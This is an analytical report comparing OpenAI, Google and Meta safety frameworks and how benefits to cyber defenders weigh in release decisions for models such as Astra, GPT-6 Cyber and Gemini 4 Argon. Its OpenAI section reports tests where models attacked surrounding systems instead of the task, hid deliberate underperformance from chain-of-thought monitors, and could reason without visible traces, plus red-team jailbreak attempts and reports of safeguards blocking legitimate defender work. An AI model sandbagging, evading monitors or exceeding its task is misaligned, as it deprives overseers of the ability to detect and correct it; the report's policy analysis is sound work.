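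To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions and extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some developer requests, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

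OpenAI's own tests exposed a more serious weakness. Its monitors depend partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra reveals less there than its predecessor did. When OpenAI instructed the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to do badly.

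OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In effect, the company traded one safeguard, monitoring, for another, better behaviour, rather than weighing risk against benefit. One problem with this trade is that a model that can hide underperformance could also distort the tests OpenAI uses to judge its behaviour. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitoring beyond "a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. This resembles a risk ceiling, but OpenAI did not specify the limit there and promised to explain its approach in the following months.

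The Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Both drew on an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI summarized in the system card, omitting details that might help attackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, lists the seven most important things to know about the launch, none of which is a benefit to defenders.

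The framework would lead us to expect this, because its release standard considers only risk. OpenAI therefore did not have to compare a general release with giving Astra only to defenders, the way Anthropic released Mythos Preview. Suppose that a release to vetted defenders carries 2 units of risk and a general release carries 6. The general release is then worthwhile only if it adds more than 4 units of benefit. Under its framework, OpenAI needed to establish only that 6 units of risk was low enough. The added benefit may well have been more than 4 units, because Astra has many uses outside security, but the framework gave OpenAI no reason to estimate it.

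### Who got which version

OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders. Developers and paid ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but blocked the creation of exploits (working attacks that use such flaws).

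Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security research. OpenAI planned to release Astra first to a small group of testers for advanced security work and then expand access through Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI also measured how much Astra's safeguards hinder defenders. Security teams often need a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real, before they can decide which flaws to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for these exploits with its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. In a separate test of more advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, Astra completed only 3.5% even with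 Daybreak Blue.

These figures put a number on what a safeguard takes away, which the benefits side of the decision usually lacks. OpenAI uses them to check that Astra's safeguards leave room for useful defensive work, in line with the framework's instruction to prefer less disruptive measures. The figures count the tasks that Astra completed, but they don't measure whether systems became safer as a result. They also show how much the safeguards depend on vetting. Someone who steals a Daybreak Blue account gets a model that will usually write a proof-of-concept exploit on request, so OpenAI requires extra account security from individual members and includes compromised accounts in its threat model.

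On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work that it also rated Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that only a select group of Daybreak Red customers got it at first, and that OpenAI plans to extend it to the rest. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes this limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI had released its previous cyber model, which it rated High, to Daybreak Red without first limiting it to a smaller group.

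GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 known flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. The Firefox result is better evidence of a defensive benefit because it led to fixes that protect everyone who installs them, while attackers could use the Linux exploits as easily as defenders could.

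Vetting customers does not guard against a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* addresses this concern by describing a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI also announced monitoring for misuse.

The restricted models differ from the general ones more in which requests they refuse than in capability. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and Astra 42.4%, a modest gap if the two were tested under similar conditions. The pattern was similar in the previous generation, where GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced security requests and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding flaws and writing them up. An attacker who got past Astra's safeguards would therefore have much of the capability that OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Red, so vetting protects the public only as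 long as those safeguards also hold.

### The defender's window

OpenAI set out its "defender's window" argument in an October 2026 policy paper. It argues that if defenders' advantage is only temporary, those who wait for access lose time they cannot get back. OpenAI had already used this argument in an access decision in August, but not in its reasons for releasing Astra to the public.

| Date (2026) | Decision | Who gets access | Role of defensive benefit |
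|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra and pauses some work | Government agencies and safety organisations, for testing | A closing aim, not a reason for any of the steps |
| 10 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated High | Approved Daybreak Red users | The main reason for release |
| 18 August | OpenAI slows training and extends monitoring | No release | A way to lower risk: models will defend against other models |
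| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and finds the safeguards sufficient | A few testers for advanced security work, then Daybreak Blue | A reason to give vetted users more access, and a "central pillar" of OpenAI's safety approach |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | Daybreak organisations, then paying users and developers | No role in the safety overview; in the system card, a reason to give vetted users more access |
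| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical | Select Daybreak Red customers | The purpose of the model, and a reason to expand access later |

The release of 10 August contains the clearest weighing of benefit against risk. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warned that defenders had a "narrowing window" to prepare before attackers used AI at scale. It acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment, but said that giving defenders access was crucial "despite these risks".

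The framework doesn't provide for this argument, because benefits don't count towards its release standard. OpenAI reported that the model was High and not Critical, and its post listed controls including identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and, for individual accounts, hardware security keys from September. OpenAI did not state in the post that these controls sufficiently minimised the risk, although it may have reached that finding internally. It did state this for Astra three weeks later. Its public explanation here was that the benefits justified going ahead, a defence it made more openly than for any other release. It put off publishing a system card until later, so outsiders had little material with which to check the release.

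On the same day, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) cited a "growing defense gap" to justify supplying the company's models to security companies. Defenders can have an advantage despite this gap. A defender with a strong model may find flaws faster than most attackers can, while most organisations remain too slow to fix them.

Wider access to Daybreak helps directly if defenders lack good models. But if the people who maintain software lack time, many new discoveries may only lengthen the queue, and an attacker with a similar model could also find each unfixed flaw. OpenAI's work gives examples of both. Google fixed a serious Chrome flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control, and at the time of the announcement OpenAI was still working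 with others to disclose and fix such discoveries.

The window argument favours early access for defenders now, but it weakens once attackers have similar models or defenders have fixed most of the flaws those models can find. A company that relies on it should therefore say how it would recognise that the window had closed. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in that judgement. In September, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, reported that the company would pair GPT-6 Cyber with a security product, much as it had paired its GPT models with ChatGPT. This interest is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the company's own forecasts, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, since a product that fixes software helps its customers as well as earning money.

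OpenAI's newer writing on risk offers a possible place for that evidence. Its September guidelines cover safety cases, which are arguments about risk, so a benefit could count in one only by making harm less likely. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account, covers protections. Neither subject calls for weighing a model's value to medicine or to customers against its dangers. But a safety case could include the claim that defenders will use a model to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI would then need to show how many defenders have access, what they have found, and how quickly people install the fixes. Reviewers could use that evidence to test the defender's window, which OpenAI now presents as a reason for urgency.

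### Outside checks and criticism

Besides Irregular's outside testing of Astra's capabilities, four private organisations tried to break its safeguards. OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked an attempt, so they could probe more systematically than ordinary users can. They looked for attacks that would unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new attacks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them and continued testing.

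The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily Astra might escape monitoring. It found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads the chain of thought then has nothing to inspect. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall. OpenAI released Astra with that question unanswered, even though its own tests had shown that monitoring was getting harder.

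SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured usefulness as well as safety. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. An outsider could use results like these to judge whether a safeguard was worth the loss in usefulness, at least for the questions in the test.

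These reviewers could verify some of the evidence, but none of these tests could show that the remaining risk was low enough. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership made that judgement, and the public can read only a summary of the internal report. The Astra decision therefore partly passes the checkable test.

The Michael Dukakis Institute made a related criticism of the rating. It thought OpenAI had disclosed unusually well, including facts against the company's own interest, but it objected that OpenAI had set the "Critical" threshold, designed the scale, and done the assessment itself. No outsider can say how the rating compares with another developer's. The institute proposed a public registry of models that cross important thresholds, with the evaluations behind each classification and the safeguards required for release. OpenAI's published definition and test results partly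 answer the institute's objection, because another laboratory could run some of the same tests on its own models, but they don't settle where the threshold should be.

Defenders complained instead that the safeguards were too strict. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes security teams whose requests AI models often refused. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's limits would block some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including interruptions to long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It promised to adjust them and to widen access through Daybreak.

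OpenAI has accepted a loss to defenders to keep the risk from the public version down, at least for a time. Each time it loosens a safeguard or admits another group to Daybreak, it will have to weigh the benefit to defenders against the added risk. These changes deserve as much evidence as the launch, since each one can raise the risk without a new model or rating. The embedded assessments OpenAI has arranged could give outsiders a better view of such changes, though OpenAI announced the assessments only after it had released both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber.

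## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: access and innovation in the choice of safeguards

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is clearest about the role of benefits in decisions about security. For a model that could greatly help cyberattackers, the company recommends only moderate protection of the weights, partly because defenders could use AI too and partly because stronger security would slow innovation. The framework is much vaguer about how benefits affect the company's decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

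Version 1.0 of the framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and version 3.0 added harmful manipulation. In version 3.1, the company calls itself Google rather than Google DeepMind.

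### From an alert to an approval

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It has set five, all for severe harm, based on whether a model can do the following: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with high-impact cyberattacks; manipulate people on a large scale; substantially accelerate AI progress; or replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost.

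Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, that Google cannot rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. Version 3.0 gave almost the same description for a Critical level, but only as an illustration, and had no rules for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 added rules but lowered the stated severity, which is odd for a model that might escape its developer's control.

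Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. If the model crosses an alert threshold, staff study how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. Most plans include safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, account bans and identity checks. But if Google finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL, it may change the alert threshold instead. Changing the threshold is reasonable because an early warning loses its value if it goes off too often. But the absence of an alert is then informative only to someone who knows whether the threshold has changed.

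Once safeguards are in place, Google assesses the residual risk and, if the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, prepares a safety case. An internal "governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before the release. For misuse risks, this approval applies only to external releases, so Google can keep developing the model and using it internally before approval. For AI research and misalignment risks, high-risk internal uses also need approval.

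Under version 3.0, the governance function had to find the safety case adequate. It now has to find the risk acceptable, with the safety case as supporting evidence. The new standard is closer to what matters but harder for outsiders to check, because they can look for gaps in an argument more easily than in someone's sense of what is acceptable.

Google also made it easier to skip a new assessment for an updated model. Version 3.0 required one whenever an update brought meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

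### Where benefits appear in the text

| Subject | What Google writes in version 3.1 | Decision it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The framework "enables Google's AI innovation and deployment" | None |
| Revisions | The framework will evolve as Google better understands risks and benefits | Setting levels, or any other rule |
| Trusted testers | A small, low-risk release may go ahead without the full capability assessment | Accepting residual risk |
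| Size of the release | Small, private releases may pose much less risk than public ones | Judging whether safeguards suffice |
| Proportionality | Safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation" | Judging whether safeguards suffice |
| Open weights | The benefits of releasing the weights may outweigh the risks | Choosing security measures and accepting the resulting risk |
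| Cyberattacks | Automated defence and costs to innovation count against stronger security | Choosing security measures |
| Manipulation | Social defences and costs to innovation count against stronger security | Choosing security measures |
| Accelerated AI research | Costs to innovation count against the strongest security | Choosing security measures |
| Automated AI research | Exceptional security is worth substantial costs to innovation | Choosing security measures |

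Google defines its levels by harm, and none of these passages directly changes that. Google DeepMind described its choice of levels as conservative in version 2.0 but left that remark out of versions 3.0 and 3.1.

Defenders can still affect whether a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). A model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps with attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, and expected harm depends on how good the defences are. Suppose severe means 100 units of harm a year, and a model would enable four extra attacks a year, each causing 30 units. The expected harm is 120 units, so the model reaches the level. If faster patching stops two of those attacks, the expected harm falls to 60 units and the same model no longer reaches it.

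Counting defensive use this way is fair. But the potential for automated defence is also one of Google's reasons for accepting less security, so the company could count the same patches again when it chooses how well to protect the weights.

### Security and its cost to innovation

For a model at the cyber CCL, Google recommends "Security Level 2+". This is Level 2 of RAND's scheme for protecting model weights, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might be interested in such a model, but concludes that higher security, which would hinder innovation, is probably not warranted, because society could adapt to a theft and use automated cyber-defence.

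Google's passage is more explicit than any in Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's framework. Google names access and innovation as benefits that affect its choice of safeguards, and states whether they favor stricter or looser ones. It also acknowledges that its choice leaves a risk of theft by a state.

The argument is weaker than its presentation suggests. Defenders can respond to a theft only if they know about it, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Defenders would also need a comparable model, and people would have to install the patches before the thief exploited the flaws. Google refers only to the "potential" for such a defence. It also doesn't say how the safeguards would harm innovation, whether by slowing research, by limiting how many staff can access the weights or in some other way, so readers cannot compare that harm with the risk.

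When Google raised its recommendation from Level 2 to Level 2+ in version 3.1, it kept this reasoning word for word, although it had previously used the same sentence to argue against anything above Level 2. The sentence can evidently be used to justify whichever level Google has chosen, and presumably could have justified Level 3. Ten days before version 3.1 came out, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding flaws, so Google had new evidence to consider.

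For weapons, Google recommends the same security level for different reasons. It accepts that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build and that a leak could be highly damaging. But the people who would gain most from the model have few or moderate resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal it. This overlooks that a more capable thief could steal the weights and then sell or publish them. If a model that could help with cyberattacks needs less security because defences against them are good, a model that could help with biological attacks should need more because those defences are poor.

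Google is more willing to give up some innovation for security where AI research is concerned. It recommends Level 3 security for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and Level 4 for one that could automate the work of its research teams, even though this may hinder innovation. This is the only one of the five cases in which Google considers the harm to innovation and accepts it without reservations about the security level. However, it adds that the whole industry must adopt Level 4, and it does not promise to do so alone.

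### What counts as acceptable

If a model reaches a capability level for misuse, Google considers the remaining risk acceptable when safeguards "have brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level", which is circular. Google lists four considerations that can inform the judgement, none of them about benefits: how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and how often people have attempted similar misuse and with what results.

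A model's benefits may affect the choice of safeguards through the note on proportionality. On one reading, Google means that larger risks need stronger safeguards, in which case a model's usefulness is irrelevant. On another, a safeguard that holds back innovation too much is disproportionate, and Google could accept more risk to avoid using it. The phrase "balancing safety with innovation" fits the second reading better, but nothing else in the note shows which one Google means.

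Version 3.0 introduced the criteria with "if, for example", which left room for Google to accept a risk on grounds it hadn't listed. Version 3.1 tightens the rule by using only "if". It also makes a more modest claim about how well the rule works, dropping "reliably" from the statement that Google's process would "reliably prevent" models with unacceptable risks from reaching users.

A separate condition covers security. Google can meet it by reaching the recommended security level, by finding its existing protection adequate for some other reason, or through the exception for open weights. That exception requires only that the benefits exceed the risks (B > R), with no limit on how large the risks can be.

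The exception is narrower than it first appears, because the condition on safeguards seems to apply as well. Google notes that anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. A company that took this seriously would find it very hard to show that an openly released model with dangerous capabilities posed an acceptable risk, whatever its benefits. The exception matters most for Gemma, Google's family of lightweight open models, if one of them ever reaches one of the framework's capability levels.

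Version 3.1 thus fails the bounded test on weight security. It partly passes on safeguards, but only if "acceptable" means a limit that doesn't depend on how useful the model is.

### How other developers' models change the answer

Google uses two baselines for misuse. To decide whether a model has reached a capability level, it compares the model against a fixed baseline of a world without generative AI. But when it judges the residual risk, it can take competitors' current models into account. If a competitor's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google considers that its own release probably adds little risk.

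The reasoning is sound for one company at a time but can fail when several companies use it. Suppose criminals would cause 20 units of harm with access to either of two models, and 22 with access to both. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 2 units. If both release their models on that basis, the public bears 22 units of harm, although each company counted only 2.

OpenAI's competitor clause requires a public acknowledgement and safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google's framework doesn't require Google to disclose that a competitor's model influenced its decision, or to have stronger safeguards than the competitor, although it does in one of the framework's examples. The criteria for AI research and misalignment leave out competitors' models and include the model's own tendencies instead.

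For all the risks, the security Google chooses also depends on its competitors. Google may judge its security adequate if it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities or risks, so low standards across the industry could justify low standards at Google. It argues that its recommendations have "limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. This is partly right, because protecting one dangerous model achieves little if a thief can get an equivalent one elsewhere. But the argument doesn't apply to a company that reaches a dangerous capability first, which is when its security matters most.

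### Gemini 3.1 Pro: an alert, but no Critical level

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks at its release in February 2026. It had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro, released three months earlier. In a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies, Google reported that both models had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but that neither gave attackers enough help to reach the CCL. Google said it was continuing to deploy mitigations for cyber risks.

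Under version 3.0 of the framework, then in force, staying below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) was enough to justify the release. Google therefore did not need to cite benefits to defenders in its cyber finding, and it did not cite any.

Much therefore depends on where Google draws the line between an alert and a CCL. That line depends on expected harm. In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it had based its weapons scenarios on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and it called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain". If the estimate is too low, Google can judge a model acceptable before anyone asks whether its safeguards are good enough.

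### Argon and Carbon: defenders first

Defensive use became much more prominent in the autumn of 2026. On 2 September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's cyber defence tools. Four weeks later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which it presented as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

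Google first released Argon to a select group of defenders in the Fairwind Program, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. These users got the model without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Kavukcuoglu opened the model to everyone on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement.

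Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. A discovery like that is a good reason to give defenders access to the model, but it doesn't count under the framework's criteria for accepting misuse risk. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google made its most visible decision about defensive use under rules that don't mention such use.

A provision added in version 3.1 of the framework makes it easier for Google to give a model to a small number of trusted testers. Google can skip the full capability assessment if its governance function finds that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability level. This is sensible for a handful of testers, but a model could be well past the level, and without the assessment nobody would know how far.

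Google defines a "low-risk" external release by its size and who receives it, regardless of whether safeguards are switched on. A small release without safeguards could therefore qualify, even though a stolen account would be far more dangerous without them. The governance function ought to treat releases with and without safeguards differently, and the text allows this, but the definition doesn't prompt it.

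Google treats restricted access as a safeguard. The mitigations chapter of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the Fairwind Program alongside model training and monitoring after launch. Whether this classification is right depends on what restricted access is compared with. Suppose the version without guardrails would pose 10 units of risk if everyone had it, 2 if only vetted defenders did, and none if Google released it to nobody. Vetting reduces risk by 8 units compared with a public release. But compared with no release, the programme adds 2 units, which only its benefit to defenders can justify. If a company records the programme only as a mitigation, it does not have to show that benefit.

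Justifying the 13 days also requires some evidence that hospitals and other users had time to install the fixes. Defenders may have kept an advantage afterwards because they had a version without guardrails, but only if the public version's safeguards hold. Google tested how many harmful cyber requests the safeguards cover and how well they resist attempts to bypass them.

Google also reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. On that finding, Argon would fall short of the capability level for accelerated research, at which Google raises its recommended security to Level 3.

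On 28 October, 15 days after Argon's general release, Google announced another model, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, described as the company's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that again only cyber defenders had access at first. Giving defenders a head start had become a regular practice within a month, but Google's framework has no rule for when to offer one or how long it should last.

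### Who can check the judgement

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter by a member of GovAI, welcomes the Tracked levels and the stronger security. It criticizes the framework on external accountability because the framework allows for outside experts "as needed" but does not specify when Google will consult them, what they will do or what information they will receive. The reviewer suggests that Google publish reports on overall risk, as Anthropic does.

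In a single short paragraph on governance, Google states that it has assigned responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns. The reviewer points out that the paragraph doesn't identify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. These gaps matter particularly for weighing benefits. If safety staff wanted stronger safeguards and product staff objected that these would hinder innovation, outsiders don't know who would decide between them.

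The reviewer also objects that Google does not explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm from weapons. The distinction matters because Google requires a safety case only at a Critical level, so it does not have to make one for a harm it classifies as significant.

Google makes few promises about disclosure. If a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments. But Google itself decides whether it has mitigated the risk, so when it judges a model safe enough to release, it may also conclude that it has no reason to tell anyone. The framework does not commit Google to publishing its reasoning for a release, and on its text alone it fails the checkable test.

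Google's past conduct gives the critics some support. At the Seoul summit it promised transparency about its models' capabilities and risk assessments, yet it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, as Fortune (2025) reported. A spokesperson said on 2 April that more safety information was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still published no card. When the card appeared, an expert on AI governance called it meagre. Google then told Fortune that it would issue a fuller safety report once per model family. The expert worried that versions adapted for purposes such as cybersecurity might then get no published evaluation of their own, though they can behave quite differently from the original model.

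The Argon report is a great improvement. It runs past 90 pages and has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to Argon's safety on the day of the model's general release. In practice, Google partly passes the checkable test for Argon. It published an extensive assessment and brought in outside testers, but its own governance function decided whether the risk was acceptable.

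Restricted releases remain harder to examine. Google DeepMind's index of model cards, *Model cards*, had an entry dated 5 November but none for Carbon, which defenders had begun to receive about a week earlier. Google may have been waiting for a wider release, and a card would be of limited use to people who could not yet use the model. But the public bears part of the risk as soon as the first outside users have access, especially if their version has fewer safeguards. When that access begins, Google could publish a short notice stating which levels the model had reached, whether it had completed the full assessment, and how Google expected the early release to benefit defenders.

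## Meta's framework: a benefits section without a method

Meta is the only one of the four companies whose framework has a separate section on benefits. In that section, "Benefits Assessment", Meta argues that it should consider benefits as well as risks, but it doesn't explain how. Its rule for releasing dangerous models makes no exception for useful ones. Meta also promises to study whether a model with strong cyber skills helps attackers or defenders more, which none of the other three frameworks does. However, Meta left this study out of its assessment of the first model that clearly called for one.

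### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta (2025) published the first version of its framework in February 2025 as the *Frontier AI Framework*. The second version, dated 7 April 2026, is called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta was still applying it in July and has promised to update it at least every twelve months.

In both versions, Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent. It writes "threat scenarios", the chains of events that could lead to each catastrophe, and tests how much a model would help bring one about. It then rates the model's risk without safeguards as critical, high or moderate (in version 2, "moderate or lower"). The first version covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and version 2 adds loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system.

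Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If three companies had equally dangerous models, none would be unique, so none would be critical. In version 2, Meta mostly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome.

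The new wording leaves less room for benefits, because more models need safeguards however useful they are. It also makes it harder to argue that a model is harmless because similar ones exist. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes 16 tasks that could hold up someone trying to make and use a biological weapon. Without safeguards, Muse Spark gave possibly enabling help on 8 of them, and an existing model with openly available weights did so on 9. Meta rated Muse Spark high and added safeguards. Under the 2025 wording, it could have cited the comparison as evidence that the model enabled nothing unique.

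The change from "stop" to "develop with mitigations" at the critical threshold works in the other direction. The 2025 framework required Meta to pause development of a critical model until it found adequate safeguards. Meta could also give the model a lower rating if its experts found further barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe and it added those barriers to the framework as new scenarios. "Stop" was therefore never final, and the substance of the rule has changed less than its label. But the default is now to continue with safeguards, so someone has to make a case for halting development rather than for continuing it. That is harder to do if colleagues expect great things of the model.

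| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 | Room for benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard | "Uniquely enable" a threat scenario | "Substantially contribute" to one | Smaller: more models need safeguards |
| Critical models | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Larger: a promising model continues by default |
| High models | Do not release; reduce risk to moderate | Deploy once safeguards reduce risk to moderate or lower | Similar, with a more permissive default |
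| Models below critical | Meta considers risks and benefits in deciding how to develop and release them | No equivalent statement | Less clear |
| Benefits assessment | Section 4.3 | The same section, almost word for word | Unchanged |
| Open release | Meta intends to continue it | Meta treats it as one form of release among several | Smaller |

The statement about models below the critical threshold was Meta's most explicit about where benefits count. It implied that benefits would not affect decisions at the critical level. (The statement refers to a section 4.4 for details, but Meta presumably meant section 4.3, the benefits assessment, which ends the chapter in AGORA's copy.) Meta dropped the statement from version 2, and the change log does not mention the removal. In version 2, Meta promises to justify its modifications in the log, but the log lists the changes without giving reasons.

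*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the first version for its very high cyber thresholds and very general commitments. Version 2 partly addresses the first complaint. In 2025, Meta's main scenario for a network attack involved a fully patched company network with the best available protections. The scenario now involves a network with the security typical of its kind, which a less capable model could break into.

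### What the benefits section contains

In Section 4.3, which is four paragraphs long, Meta gives three reasons why benefits are hard to measure. First, they emerge gradually, often on a different timescale from the risks, so the balance between the two can shift. Second, many have no natural unit. Access to advanced models clearly helps scientists, for example, but the value of their research is extremely hard to estimate and also depends on other discoveries. Third, even where a figure exists, such as revenue or higher productivity, someone has to judge how much it matters to society.

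These difficulties are real, but Meta acknowledges that risk is also hard to quantify, and it has still made a start on quantifying it. Its framework spends about 14 pages on evaluations and safeguards and gives example pass marks for several tests. In one test of dangerous biology, for instance, a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests. Such figures are crude, but they are specific enough for a critic to argue that 80% is too low. Meta could have made a similarly crude start on quantifying benefits.

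Meta says it considers benefits anyway because they are the reason to build advanced AI, and because doing so helps it check that it is delivering them. It adds that thinking about benefits helps it choose safeguards that address significant risks without destroying what makes the model useful. This last reason is the most practical because it connects benefits to the choice of safeguards, much as OpenAI's preference for less disruptive measures does.

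Meta could have built a method on a step it already takes. Early in development, it outlines each model's capabilities, intended uses, planned form of release and "anticipated benefits", and compares them with those of its own and other companies' models. This comparison could show which benefits would be new, but Meta uses it to find a "reference class" of similar models, which helps it predict risks and choose tests and safeguards. The framework doesn't require anyone to check before release whether the expected benefits have materialised or whether the safeguards have removed them.

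Meta also doesn't have to publish the list. It promises a preparedness report for each frontier model it releases widely, and its description of the contents runs to more than a page. The report covers ratings, test results, safeguards, known weaknesses and the reasons for Meta's decision in each area of risk, but not benefits. Anthropic gives just as little method for its risk-benefit determination, but it does have to publish its conclusion.

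No one at Meta is assigned to assess benefits. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk ratings and judge whether a model is ready. The Chief AI Officer, who has a large stake in the models' success, must also approve releases. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta hired Alexandr Wang as Chief AI Officer in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which he had cofounded. High hopes for a model could easily sway a close decision about its safeguards, and nobody would know without a record of how the decision was made.

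Meta's framework only partly passes the explicit test. It ties benefits to development and deployment decisions in general, but not to any particular decision, and it assigns them no specific weight.

### How firm the ceiling is

Meta may release a high- or critical-risk model only if safeguards reduce its risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model, one that could not substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios. This is a risk ceiling because it depends only on what the model could help someone do. Nothing in section 4.3 allows a higher risk because of a model's benefits.

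Meta's framework also has neither OpenAI's clause that relaxes the rule when a competitor releases a dangerous model nor Google's exception for open weights. It does let Meta re-evaluate its safeguards as industry practices change.
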